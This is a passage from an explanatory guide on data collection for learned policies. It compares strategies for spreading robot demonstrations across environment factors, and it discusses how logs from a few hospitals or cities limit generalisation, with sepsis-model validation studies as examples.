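| How the team spends the extra demonstrations | 20 extra | 100 extra |
|---|---|---|
| On the pair with the steepest curve | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Equally on all factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| On the factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| By Re-Mix, an automatic weighting method | 45.0% | 47.2% |

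On physical robots, the advantage over other methods reached 26 percentage points. That figure is much less certain than the simulation results because Zha and colleagues ran only about 15 trials per policy, compared with about 4,000 in simulation. If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 15 trials has a standard error of 13 points.

Spreading demonstrations over all the factors sometimes works better than concentrating on one pair. In a simulated pick-and-place task where the factors mattered about equally, 20 demonstrations gave 67.5% success when spread over all of them, compared with 62.0% for the steepest pair. Predictions also become less accurate for large budgets, so Zha and colleagues suggest collecting in batches and testing again between them. A version of the method that needs no robot trials worked nearly as well in most tests. It measures how closely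 the network's internal representations of images from the target setting match those of training images.

The curves don't fully separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more data. Some factors, such as table texture, took only four preset values. A steep curve for texture could mean that the policy needs either new textures or more data on those four.

An alternative is to record more demonstrations where the policy fails, though the worst failures may not be the best places to record. On a task where the robot sets a cup upright, Liao and colleagues raised the average score by 0.61 on a three-point scale by adding demonstrations in configurations where they had seen the policy fail. Adding them in the configurations with the lowest predicted scores raised it by only 0.45. In both cases, most of the other configurations didn't improve, and a few got worse. The result is tentative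 because they tested only two tasks.

### Collection plans that rely on factors combining

Covering every combination of factors soon becomes impractical. With $N$ factors that can each take $k$ values, there are $k^N$ combinations, or 1,024 for five factors with four values each. But a policy that has seen a red fork on a low table and a blue fork on a high one may also handle a red fork on a high table. If so, the team only needs to cover each value of each factor, and the number of changes it must make grows roughly in proportion to $kN$.

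Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several plans of this kind in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. In the L plan, the team changes one factor at a time and always returns to the same starting configuration. In the Stair plan, it also changes one factor at a time but leaves earlier changes in place, so it records more varied combinations.

In simulation, Stair was the only plan that improved much when the researchers doubled the dataset from 500 to 1,000 demonstrations without changing the factors more often. Adding demonstrations in a single configuration didn't produce good generalisation. More recordings of the same configurations can therefore help if they are varied enough.

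Gao and colleagues had a physical robot put a fork into a container, and varied the fork, its position, the container, and the table's height and surface. Both plans covered all the values with 16 configurations and 160 demonstrations. They recorded all the demonstrations in one office kitchen, then tested the policies in two others. Some of the tests also changed the fork, container or table height. The results table lists successes out of 40.

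| Collection plan | Also trained on earlier robot data | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration, 160 demonstrations | 1 | Not tested |
| L | 24 | 11 |
| Stair | 31 | 0 |

By the definition used so far, rearranging a kitchen creates a new environment, and it costs much less than travelling to another kitchen. The plans depended heavily on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations. In the original kitchen, the L policy succeeded in 59 of 90 tests of new pairs of values with that data and in 28 without it.

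The same policy handled some combinations of factors poorly. It succeeded in only 2 of 9 tests that changed both the fork's position and the table's height, because each affects how the arm has to move. A team may need to record such combinations directly.

In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to the words in a robot's instructions. They trained six models on data in which, for example, every cube was red, then tested them on combinations that separated colour from shape. Most of the models relied heavily on colour and least on size and verbs. The researchers therefore spent more of the budget on the factors that models tend to underuse.

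With 100 demonstrations of picking up buns by colour and position, this plan succeeded in 54% of trials. Random selection achieved 48% and the L plan 38%, even with 200 demonstrations. Covering all 16 instructions with 100 demonstrations did worse than this plan, probably because each instruction had only about six. The L plan did worse than random selection in all of Qi and colleagues' physical tests, although it had generally beaten random selection in Gao and colleagues' simulations of pairs of factors. No single plan is best for every set of factors. Each percentage comes from only 48 trials.

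### When to stay in the same environments

A policy that performs badly in its training environments often first needs more or better data from those environments. *Splat2Act* (2026) adapted a robot model to the objects and containers in a particular office. Under training conditions, the model succeeded in 22% to 44% of trials with eight trajectories per object-container pair, and in 75% to 88% with 24. The comparison didn't include new offices, but a policy that fails in a familiar office is unlikely to do well in an unfamiliar one.

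High randomness is another reason to collect more trajectories in each environment. If $W/B$ is 99 instead of 9, the allocation rule gives about 20 trajectories per environment at a cost ratio of 4, and about 100 at a ratio of 100. Tasks that need precision, such as fitting the peg into a narrow hole, also justify more demonstrations.

Further recordings in the same environments are more useful if they start from unusual positions. If the agent will only work in the environments where the team recorded the data, its weaker performance in new environments doesn't matter.

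### What to record with each trajectory

Every trajectory should carry an identifier for its environment and any known details, such as the room, software version and date. Without identifiers, the team can't split the data by environment or find which environments a policy fails in. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns against simply pooling data from different regions or periods.

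The team should also record who or what chose the actions and, for a program, the probability of each chosen action. Many methods for estimating a new policy's return from old data multiply each trajectory's return by

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ the behaviour policy. For decisions made by doctors, $\beta$ is unknown, as *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* points out in a study of sepsis treatment. Even a known $\beta$ would not make the method safe there. Doctors rarely leave critical patients untreated, so a policy that never treats them would give almost no weight to the recordings in which such patients died. Its estimated return could be misleadingly high.

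Finally, the team should count the trajectories from each environment. If environment $i$ supplies $n_i$ trajectories and each counts equally in an average, the effective number of environments is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

Suppose a dataset covers ten hospitals, with 9,100 trajectories from one and 100 from each of the others. Its effective number of hospitals is 1.2. Giving the smaller hospitals more weight in training can partly correct the imbalance, but 100 trajectories may be too few to represent a hospital well.

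### Logs from a few hospitals, cities or warehouses

Organisations with large logs often have data from only a few environments. Ten million delivery trips in two cities contain a lot of information about those cities, but only two examples of how cities differ. The size of the dataset is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained on it will be reliable in a third city.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in American hospitals, illustrates the risk. It uses hospital records to estimate how likely each patient is to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between sites. *Patient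 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the range in outside tests at 0.47 to 0.83, and the low end is no better than chance, which is 0.5.

The model predicts risk and doesn't choose treatments, so this doesn't directly measure an agent's generalisation gap. Differences in patients, record-keeping or the definition of sepsis may also explain part of the fall. Epic has since released a second version, for which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the study recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

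*Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues, 2023) tested the value of adding a second hospital while keeping the amount of data fixed. The model predicts whether a blood test will find bacteria. Trained on 6,000 patients from one Dutch hospital, it scored 0.739 at a hospital in Boston. Trained on 3,000 patients from each of two Dutch hospitals, it scored 0.756, a small but statistically significant gain. In a second comparison, with a different pair of training hospitals, the gain of 0.010 could have been due to chance. Although the two-hospital model ranked patients in Boston better, its high risk estimates there were too high.

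Even data from many hospitals may not be enough if the right answer depends on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. They had done very well on data from many institutions but did much worse at one new hospital. Who goes to intensive care depends partly on how many beds and staff are available, which differs between hospitals. Models trained with the same method on the new hospital's own data did very well there.

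A team with logs from a few sites can start by holding out each site in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. With five hospitals, this gives five test scores. Data from more patients at those hospitals makes each score more precise but doesn't increase the number of scores. If the scores differ widely, the score at a new hospital could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

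Adding a hospital can take months of negotiation, but even a high cost justifies only a limited amount of recording at existing hospitals. If a new hospital costs 10,000 times as much as a trajectory and $W/B = 9$, the allocation rule gives 300 trajectories per hospital. The team should keep its existing logs, since storing them costs little, but spend new money on other hospitals.

If the team knows where it will use the policy, a modest amount of data from that site may be the best use of the budget. *The impact of recency and adequacy of historical information on sepsis predictions* studied two hospitals and found that predictions at one improved even when it supplied only 10% of the training data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compared models for intensive care across two hospital datasets, concluded that outside data help only where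 local data are scarce. That advice suits a hospital building a model for its own patients, but a company that plans to sell one policy to hundreds of hospitals still needs to collect data at many of them.
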